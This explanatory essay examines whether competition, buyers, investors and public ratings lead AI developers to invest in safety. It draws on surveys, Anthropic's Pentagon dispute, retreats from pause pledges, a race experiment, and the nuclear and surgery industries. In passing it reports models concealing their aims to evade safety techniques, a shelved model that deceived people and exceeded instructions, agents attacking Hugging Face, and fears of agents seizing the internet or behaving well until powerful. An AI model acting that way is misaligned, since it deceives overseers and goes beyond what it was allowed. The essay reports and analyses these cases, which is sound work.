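Suppose that several travel agencies use one developer's model to answer their customers. If the model gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses its reputation or pays a fine. The developer bears none of this directly, but it can charge the agencies more for a model that makes fewer mistakes. Each agency's cost per unit of business is:

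*c* = *a* + *b* / *N*^*β*

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is how much the agency loses from imperfect training, and *N* is the effective amount of safety training data. *β* is how fast accidents fall as the data grows. Halving the accident cost takes twice as much data if *β* is 1, and four times as much if *β* is 0.5. Both the developer and the agencies can pay for more data, though the developer's data is less suited to any one agency.

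Competition gives the agencies an extra reason to invest in safety. Suppose an agency spends $2 million on safety training and saves $1 million on accidents. Its lower costs also let it take $1.5 million of profit from its rivals, so it comes out $0.5 million ahead. The industry as a whole is $1 million worse off, because the $1.5 million only moved between agencies. Every agency has the same incentive, so together they invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit. That may not be too much for the public, since industry profit leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers.

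The developer has the opposite problem. Suppose it could spend $6 million on training that would save ten agencies $1 million each. If it can bargain for only half of that $10 million, it would lose $1 million, so it doesn't do the training. The agencies would gain by paying for it jointly, but each one negotiates alone. The result isn't certain, because competition also makes agencies more willing to pay for safety, but Tsoy concludes that the developer may well invest too little.

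Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk. The argument assumes that some business pays for each accident and that accidents become steadily rarer as the training data grows. If a stranger used the same model to plan an attack, the travel agencies would lose little or nothing, so competition between them would give them no reason to prevent it. The finding that competing firms overinvest is therefore not evidence that they would do enough to prevent the largest harms.

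### What business buyers worry about

Businesses are certainly worried about AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a 2025 survey of business leaders, which the university institute ran with the consultancy McKinsey. Security and risk were a main obstacle to the full use of AI agents for 62% of respondents, well ahead of technical limitations at 38%. The leaders were much more concerned about some risks than others:

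| Risk | Consider it relevant | Actively reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% |
| Unintended actions by AI systems | 44% | 29% |
| National security | 12% | 6% |
| Physical safety | 7% | 5% |

These answers make sense for the people who gave them. A retailer loses money when a model invents a price, but it has little reason to think about national security when it buys a chatbot, because that harm is an externality, borne mostly by others. The most encouraging figure is for unintended actions, since a method that stops an agent from deleting a customer's files might also help control a much more capable one. But only 29% were doing anything about that risk.

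In the same survey, 28% of organisations said their policies on responsible AI had improved business outcomes such as revenue, up from 21% a year earlier, while 16% said the policies had slowed down their products. These are leaders' opinions of their own policies, so they are weak evidence about sales. Among companies with revenue of at least $30 billion, 41% expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI. Regulation probably explains part of this spending, because only 12% of organisations said regulation had not influenced them.

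Evidence that published safety scores affect what companies buy is harder to find. Developers give buyers little to compare. Stanford HAI looked for nine common tests of responsible AI in the published results of seven leading models, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two. Nearly all the developers reported results on the standard capability tests. Developers also run their own safety tests, but rarely publish the results in a form that lets customers compare models.

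On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a safety index to help buyers choose. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) explains that the index rewards models for refusing plainly harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index covers requests for help with weapons, so a buyer who used it would give some weight to the safety of strangers. For now it leaves out deception and sycophancy, and it is too new to have influenced many purchases.

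Sales figures are poor evidence of whether buyers reward safety, since Claude's skill at coding also wins customers. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion in July 2026, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. Growth then slowed to 45% over the three months to September. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown largely to the quality of Anthropic's models compared with rivals such as OpenAI's Astra. If that is right, buyers were mostly responding to what the models could do.

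### What refusing the Pentagon cost

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a more direct test, because an important customer asked the company to drop a restriction meant to protect the public.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted to rule out using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that such surveillance would violate fundamental rights. Negotiations failed in February 2026. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", which bars its products from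 defence work.

The contract itself was a small loss. Even if the whole $200 million had been due in a single year, it would have been about 2% of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2025:

$0.2 billion / $9 billion ≈ 2.2%

The Pentagon followed through on its threat. It announced in a post that by June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026).

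The label could do more damage by frightening other customers. Amodei (2026) wrote in March, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, that it didn't affect the vast majority of them because it covered only work done directly for the Pentagon. In its prospectus, however, the company warned investors that customers might delay or cancel purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Fortune's *Can Anthropic's CFO sell Wall Street on an AI firm* includes a comment that businesses were putting "pencils down" on projects with the company.

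The courts have not settled the matter. In August a federal judge in California called the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate version of the label by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from roughly $14 billion in February, when the talks failed, to $47 billion by the time it filed a confidential draft of its prospectus a few months later, according to Particle News. Investors valued it at about $965 billion at that point. Anthropic could therefore afford the refusal, but the growth doesn't show that refusing was profitable. Some customers may have come to Anthropic because of the refusal and others may have stayed away, and total revenue doesn't show how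 many did either.

This partly answers the sceptics who ask when a developer last gave up something for safety. Anthropic lost a contract, took on a long legal fight and risked much more, none of which improved its product. Its reputation may have improved, at least among people who shared its concerns.

The Pentagon's reasoning should still worry anyone who expects customers to reward such restrictions. In *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Huamani (2026) quotes the appeals court's view that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent national security work. To this customer, a developer that enforced its own limits looked like an unreliable supplier. The Pentagon also said it would use several AI providers from then on, so Anthropic's limits protect the public from these uses only if the other providers insist on them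 too.

### What investors pay for

Investors bought a record amount of Anthropic's stock after the company warned in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The prospectus also says that the company's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their aims, so Anthropic may become less able to measure how well they are aligned.

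Investors may have believed the warning and bought Anthropic's stock anyway. An AI catastrophe that destroyed the company could also ruin most of their other holdings, so avoiding the stock would mean giving up the profits for little protection.

Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. A company that expected investors to reward costly precautions would presumably have drawn attention to them. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to look for information about safety incidents, testing and monitoring, which gives the company some reason to avoid embarrassing failures. But it also treats safeguards as a possible cost, telling investors to watch whether stronger ones could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models.

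Airline shareholders know that travellers could avoid their airline after a crash. A crash kills the airline's own customers and is widely reported, and investigators usually work out the cause. An AI disaster, however, might mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from the developer, and it might not be clear at first whose model was responsible, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

### Which kinds of safety sell

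Buyers pay for safety most reliably when a failure would hurt them and they would notice it. They pay for accuracy, for models that follow instructions, for data privacy and, at least after the first attack, for protection against hijacking. A developer that neglected these would lose business to one that didn't, so outside funders have little reason to pay for them.

People disagree about whether the market will support research on scheming. Some expect it to, because the largest sales will be of agents that do office work, and no business wants an agent that works against it. Others reply that a dollar spent on making a model cheaper or more capable will usually bring in more than a dollar spent on finding hidden aims. The market probably will support research on scheming that causes visible trouble. But buyers would see nothing to complain about in an agent that behaved well until it had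 more power, and they might well prefer it to a more honest but clumsier rival.

Buyers have even less reason to pay for tests of whether a model would help a stranger make a biological weapon, unless a law or the fear of a lawsuit gives them one. Limits on customers' own use of a model are even harder to sell. The Pentagon had a contract for Claude but gave up the model rather than accept two such limits.

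## Does competition reduce safety effort?

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon could turn to other AI providers. Competition may put similar pressure on every safety decision, because a developer that spends an extra month testing a model risks losing customers, staff and investors to one that doesn't. But competition can also encourage more care if customers or researchers prefer the more careful company.

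Much of the research on this question uses mathematical models of races to predict what selfish players would do under certain assumptions. There is much less evidence about what people actually do.

### A race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online to play companies competing to develop a technology. Each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They could see each other's last move, progress and accumulated risk.

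Choosing Unsafe also earned more right away. A player who chose Safe earned 1 unit of the game's currency if the rival also chose Safe and 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. A player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 units against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it averaged nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

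A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was:

setback risk = maximum risk × share of rounds played Unsafe

The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, someone who chose Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 20% risk.

These rules create a trap when the maximum risk is high. The table shows a player's expected earnings in a nine-round race.

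| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe move against a rival who is always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

At a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Unsafe can expect about 7 units each, when they could have had 59. But either player can take the whole prize from a rival who chooses Safe by making a single Unsafe move, which carries a risk of only 10%. In the group with a maximum risk of 10%, both players do slightly better if they always choose Unsafe, so that choice is hardly reckless.

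Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses in advance, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by an earlier choice between gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe, but they did not. The researchers added the 10% group later because their model predicted larger differences at low risk.

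They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions that 338 players made from the second round onwards, and found that the most reliable predictor of a player's choice was the rival's last move. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it again later, although this result was only marginally significant in the most detailed analysis.

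The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was further ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe next, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113, against the usual threshold of 0.05). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates point slightly the other way, with bigger leads associated with more Unsafe play. The first result is borderline and emerged after the planned tests had failed, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

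Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who copy successful strategies. Always choosing Unsafe did best when the maximum risk was 10%. At 60%, the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it was to start with Safe and then copy the rival. But the version of the simulation that best fitted the data was very noisy, and success had little influence on which strategies spread.

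### What the game can show about companies

The experiment can't show that competition made people less careful, because every group raced against a rival. The link between a player's move and the rival's last move may not be causal either, because each move depended on everything both players had done before.

The risk in the game also fell entirely on the player who took it. An AI company can impose much of its risk on strangers, which gives it less reason to be careful than the players had. But a company has customers, regulators and staff who may object to an unsafe decision, while a player had nobody to answer to.

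Copying a rival can increase safety as well as reduce it. In the game, players were more likely to switch to Safe if their rival had just chosen it. But they saw the rival's move immediately, whereas one AI company can't easily tell whether another has cut its safety tests short. If companies respond to one another as the players did, a company that wants rivals to copy its caution has to let them see it.

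### How companies weakened their promises to pause

Rivals copied one of Anthropic's precautions, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The original RSP also contained Anthropic's promise to pause if safeguards fell behind.

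Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy. The AI Monitor's newsletter article *The Voluntary Brake* describes the replacement as safety roadmaps, regular risk reports and commitments that depend more directly on what rivals do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which remained in the July revision.

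Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who doubted that unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) also said it had learned a lot about the policy's shortcomings in more than two years of using it, so competition may not have been the only reason for the change.

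In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and will now release a model whenever it finds its own arguments for release reasonable. He gives it some credit for honesty, since openly withdrawing a promise damages trust less than quietly breaking it just before a launch.

Whether a lone pause is futile depends partly on who is ahead. Suppose Anthropic leads its nearest rival by eight weeks and pauses for six. It is still first, and the most capable models arrive six weeks later than otherwise. If the two companies were level, the same pause would put Anthropic six weeks behind, and the rival's model would arrive on time. Anthropic's argument is therefore weaker for a leader than for a company that is level or behind.

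Another problem with the argument is that every company can use it at once. Each can truthfully say that the others haven't stopped, so they all continue, even if they would all prefer to stop together. A promise to pause if rivals also pause could solve this, but only if each company could check that the others were keeping it.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped commitments to pause near danger thresholds, according to outside reviewers who graded the companies for the Future of Life Institute (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). The reviewers called the changes "moving the goalposts". Several of them are well known for their concerns about advanced AI, so they are not neutral judges, but it would be hard to describe Anthropic's change in any other way.

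Competition could explain why four competitors retreated from their safety promises. It could also be that the promises were easy to make while dangerous models were still years away, and became hard to keep as the thresholds came closer. A company without rivals might have retreated too, though it could not have used competition as an excuse, as Anthropic did.

### Four rivals call for a slower pace

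Less than seven months after Anthropic dropped its promise, Dario Amodei argued for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been speeding up AI research since about the summer, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He feared that a more capable group could take over the entire internet within 6–12 months.

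Amodei published the essay on 12 September 2026, and the other main American developers endorsed it within hours. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote that "Dario is right", Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct.

The companies' firm promises were much narrower than the headlines suggested. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, so that they could check whether it followed its own safety rules. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026), and would be free to publish what they found (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

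Amodei's other steps depended on other companies and on governments. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek a wider agreement with authoritarian countries. He said that pacing did not mean halting training. Applying the earlier argument about who is ahead to countries, he thought democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed.

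OpenAI's position was also mixed. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published six days before Amodei's essay, the company wrote that it should not necessarily pursue rapid self-improvement by AI, but it also reported strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Critics suspected commercial or political motives. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought the essay made a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, everyone would know their call for a slowdown was a bid for favourable regulation. With midterm elections 51 days away and Senator Bernie Sanders campaigning to make the most advanced AI illegal, the companies had reason to prefer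 a slowdown on their own terms.

The statements still have value for safety if fear of a harsher law persuades four rivals to be more careful. But that would mean political pressure had temporarily outweighed competition, and the effect might fade when politicians lost interest.

### The antitrust lawsuit

Competition law makes it risky for rivals to slow down together. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Their case, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, relies on section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. The subscribers argue that slower progress would reduce the value of what they pay for (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent other subscribers across the United States.

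Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to let companies discuss certain kinds of safety, while Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one to begin the work. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs use both remarks as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. OpenAI's policy chief had also confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

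The plaintiffs allege an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and their complaint contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They ask for an injunction and triple damages. They don't claim the safety concerns are fake, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety.

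A complaint is only an allegation, and four executives praising the same essay may not amount to an agreement. Even so, the threat of triple damages gives each company's lawyers a reason to discourage safety talks with rivals. Section 1 applies to agreements, so a company that slows down alone faces less legal risk, but it bears the whole commercial cost. The law therefore makes it harder to solve the problem Anthropic cited as its reason for abandoning the pause.

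### What OpenAI and Anthropic did next

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception in the model. The model would also go beyond what people asked it to do without checking with them. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, so the decision doesn't look much like a publicity exercise.

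OpenAI gave up a valuable product when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before, so its customers already had something new to buy. Customers would also have noticed the faults. A business doesn't want an agent that deceives its staff or exceeds its instructions, so holding this model back may have been good for sales in the long run. The decision is weaker evidence that OpenAI would withhold a model that worked perfectly for its customers and endangered only other people.

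OpenAI started on its other promise in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the programme falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a later agreement with the White House and didn't mention Altman's pledge. So OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, seems to have followed Anthropic's example, though perhaps only partly.

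Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators. At the end of November, it announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

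Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better misuse filters, which delayed some launches. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capability researchers.

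The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. This is a small step. If a new generation took six months to develop, the wait would add at most about 8%, and researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime. Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it might get longer.

These measures are the best evidence that a company in a close race will sometimes make a real sacrifice for safety. Anthropic announced them less than two weeks after its shares began trading, when sceptics would have expected it to be under the most pressure to grow. The misuse filters mainly protect people who aren't its customers. The company also acted alone, although it had said in February that doing so made little sense.

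However, the six-week delay may be shorter than Anthropic's lead, in which case the company gives up less than it seems to. The information comes from its chief executive, and outsiders can't easily tell when training would otherwise have started. Protecting a model from theft also protects Anthropic's most valuable property. It isn't clear that anyone else has followed. The day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

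Amodei (2026) believes that competition has helped safety more often than people realise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This is a plausible way for competition to spread safety practices, but Amodei names no company that changed its behaviour as a result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that applicants may cite a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also objects that a company racing to the top is still racing to build superintelligence, and draws its rivals into that race too.

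### When commercial pressure makes an industry safer

Airlines compete hard and rarely crash, so competition clearly doesn't ruin safety everywhere. Whether it does seems to depend on how much a failure hurts the company that causes it. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, suggested judging AI companies the way people judge airlines, by whether they are on time and how long they have gone without a crash.

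Consider the owner of a nuclear plant who wants only profit. If a neglected pump fails and the plant has to shut down for ten days, a 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $40 per megawatt-hour loses:

1,000 × 24 × 10 × $40 = $9.6 million

Regular maintenance prevents the earnings a plant loses when it is unreliable, and it removes one possible cause of an accident. The owner therefore has a reason to pay for it even if they don't care about the neighbours. GPT-6.1 Astra was a similar case, since a model that ignores its instructions is both dangerous and hard to sell.

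Competitive pressure can reduce safety effort when the saving is immediate and the harm comes later or falls on someone else. A factory manager who has to meet a target by Friday can put off servicing a machine and will usually get away with it. If the machine injures a worker a month later, people may not connect the injury with the target. Similarly, a nuclear plant owner who maintains the pumps might still refuse to pay for a stronger containment building, which produces no extra electricity and matters only in a disaster.

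Competition should push AI companies to do the safety work that buyers notice. It also pressures them to skip other safety work, because a rival that skips it can launch first.

Rules can change this, because a precaution is less of a competitive disadvantage when everyone has to take it. An airline that grounds a faulty aircraft is at little disadvantage to its rivals if the regulator has grounded the same model everywhere. Anthropic's 14-day wait currently sets it back by up to two weeks against every competitor. Amodei has asked Congress for a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and if every American developer had to wait the same 14 days, none would fall behind another by waiting.

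## Do prestige and public ratings change behaviour?

Amodei's speed limit would bind every American developer, but Congress hasn't passed one. Until it does, a company that takes an expensive precaution may gain little except a better reputation. Whether reputation is enough of an incentive depends on how much people change their behaviour when others judge their work. Some of the best evidence on this comes from heart surgery.

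### Surgeons who saw their own scores

In the 1990s, Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on its heart surgeons. The cards compared the number of each surgeon's patients who died with the number expected to die given how ill they were. A surgeon who lost eight patients would look bad if five deaths were expected, but good if ten were.

*Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic* (Kolstad 2013) used the report cards to separate surgeons' pride from their profit motive. If surgeons cared only about profit, the cards would affect their work only by changing how many patients they attracted. Kolstad estimated how much business each surgeon stood to gain by improving, based on how patients chose between surgeons. Surgeons already knew how many of their own patients had died, but the cards also showed them how well their colleagues would have done with the same patients. Kolstad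 could therefore check whether surgeons responded to this comparison even where it made no difference to demand.

They did, and this response was about four times as large as their response to profit. If the hope of winning patients had prevented ten deaths, the surgeons' other motives would have prevented about forty.

The profit response was small partly because patients rarely look at report cards. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that publishers have kept simplifying the cards to reach more patients, and that Kolstad thinks this effort may be misdirected. Surgeons seem to have been more important readers than patients.

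So the study doesn't show that pride is four times as strong as money in general. Where buyers do compare scores, the profit motive could be much stronger. The study also doesn't show that the surgeons wanted prestige. Some may have been embarrassed in front of colleagues, but others may have been upset to learn that their patients were dying unnecessarily. A private letter might have had the same effect on that second group.

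The effect is probably weaker for AI developers than for surgeons. A surgeon has a personal score, while hundreds of people share responsibility for a model. A surgeon also gives up fairly little by operating more carefully, whereas a developer that delays a model may lose months of sales. Developers could improve their ratings by publishing only the tests their models pass, much as a surgeon whose score doesn't fully account for how ill patients are could improve it by turning away the sickest.

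### Peer review at nuclear plants

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies had a strong reason to care about one another's safety, because a second accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. That year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. Every company licensed to run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it ever since.

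INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. About every two years, a team visits each plant, watches people work and compares what it sees with standards that often go beyond the law. The team includes staff from other plants, who know the job and take what they learn back to their own sites. INPO expected to borrow about 650 of them for short assignments in 2025. The plant's owner gets a written report and an overall numerical rating, and INPO then checks whether the owner has fixed the problems.

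Between visits, INPO watches data from every plant for early signs of decline. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) explains that a three-reactor station can compare its reactors with one another, and its head office can compare the company with the rest of the industry.

The chief executives also have to attend a meeting where they learn how one another's plants were rated. The Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes Michael Morris, then chairman of a company that owned dozens of power plants, who said he always knew what was going on at his two nuclear reactors but knew less about two of his coal-fired units. One of the main effects of the ratings may be that chief executives pay attention.

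Unlike Pennsylvania's report cards, INPO's detailed findings stay private. INPO argues that plant workers will speak frankly only if they trust inspectors to use the information constructively. The drawback is that people who live near a plant can't read its report.

A poor rating also raises a company's insurance premiums, because members have told INPO to send its evaluation reports to their collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. If a company ignores INPO's advice, INPO's chief executive raises this with the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, with its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. INPO also makes sure that the government regulator hears about any breach of federal rules that a company fails to report.

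### Did peer review make the plants safer?

American nuclear plants have done well since INPO began. Camacho (2026) writes in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that the United States hasn't had a nuclear accident since Three Mile Island. INPO reports that at the end of 2024 the median plant could produce more than 93% of its maximum output, and that workers' total radiation dose and the industrial accident rate were near record lows.

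Emergency shutdowns, or scrams, rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years. INPO wants to halve the number of serious equipment and operating problems from their 2021 level, but says this is "proving to be challenging".

These are INPO's figures about its own industry, but others credit it too. Camacho describes a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that modelled INPO's effects and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, calls INPO's inspections "way more intrusive" than the commission's own. But Nieh has a reason to praise INPO, because he has also cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify a plan for fewer government inspections.

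It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from INPO, because every company joined, leaving no similar plants without peer review for comparison. The government also tightened its rules after the same accident. Operators gained decades of experience, and in some places electricity companies began to compete, which made an idle reactor more expensive. Ownership has also changed. INPO had 27 members when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* was written, and has 22 now. If the number fell partly because large companies bought smaller ones' plants, the new owners may have spread good practice themselves.

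Even if INPO did cause much of the improvement, pride may not have been the main reason. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple scram costs roughly $10 million. INPO's yearly budget is about $110 million, so it would pay for itself by preventing 11 of them a year across the whole industry:

$110 million / $10 million = 11

This leaves out the time of staff whom members lend to INPO, but it suggests that following INPO's advice often makes financial sense. A chief executive with a bad rating faces embarrassment, a higher insurance bill and lost sales at the same time, and nobody has worked out how much each matters.

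### Restaurant grades

Ratings can easily get credit for improvements that would have happened anyway. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade for hygiene. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie compared the county with the rest of California and found that fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses after the grades appeared. Their study became a standard example of how requiring businesses to publish information can protect people without any further requirements.

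Years later, Daniel Ho and two co-authors disputed the result using more data. A very large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades were introduced, so illness there was likely to fall afterwards whatever restaurants did. Ho's team applied the same test to other Southern Californian counties, which hadn't changed how they graded restaurants, and found the same apparent benefit.

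The grades may still have been useful, since restaurants may well have become cleaner in ways that hospital records don't show. But a well-known study seems to have got the answer wrong even though researchers had counts of sick people, a clear starting date and neighbouring counties for comparison. Much less evidence is available for judging whether ratings make AI companies safer.

### How the AI Safety Index works

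The Future of Life Institute has graded AI companies since 2024. The first edition of its AI Safety Index covered six companies, according to the United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert*. The fourth, published in July 2026, covers nine.

The institute's staff first collected evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release or protects employees who report problems. They used public documents, news reports, test results and the companies' answers to a survey, and stopped collecting on 3 June 2026. They sorted the indicators into six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and information sharing.

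Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, on the American scale from F (0 points) to A (4 points). Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area and then averaged the six areas to get an overall score.

The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The table compares the scores with those in the institute's July 2025 edition and its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

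| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |

The average score of the seven companies graded in all three editions rose from 1.40 to 1.64 and then fell to 1.47, so overall it improved very little over a year of public grading.

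Small changes in the scores probably mean nothing. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03, and the text of the 2026 report still calls it a C+. A single reviewer can easily have a larger effect. Suppose that four reviewers grade an area and one of them gives a company a C instead of an A. The company's score for that area falls by half a point, and its overall score falls by:

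0.5 / 6 ≈ 0.08

The panel and some of the indicators also changed between editions. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in five months and then more than halved, which seems unlikely to reflect changes in what the company was doing. In December 2025 the institute gave readers an account of Chinese regulation, which may have made reviewers more generous to Chinese companies that publish little about themselves.

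### Did companies improve where they lost marks?

The reviewers' requests are more informative than the scores, because one can check whether a company did what they asked.

| Request | Made to | Result by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a full whistleblowing policy (July 2025) | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Only Anthropic had |
| Publish a safety framework (July 2025) | Z.ai, DeepSeek | Neither had |
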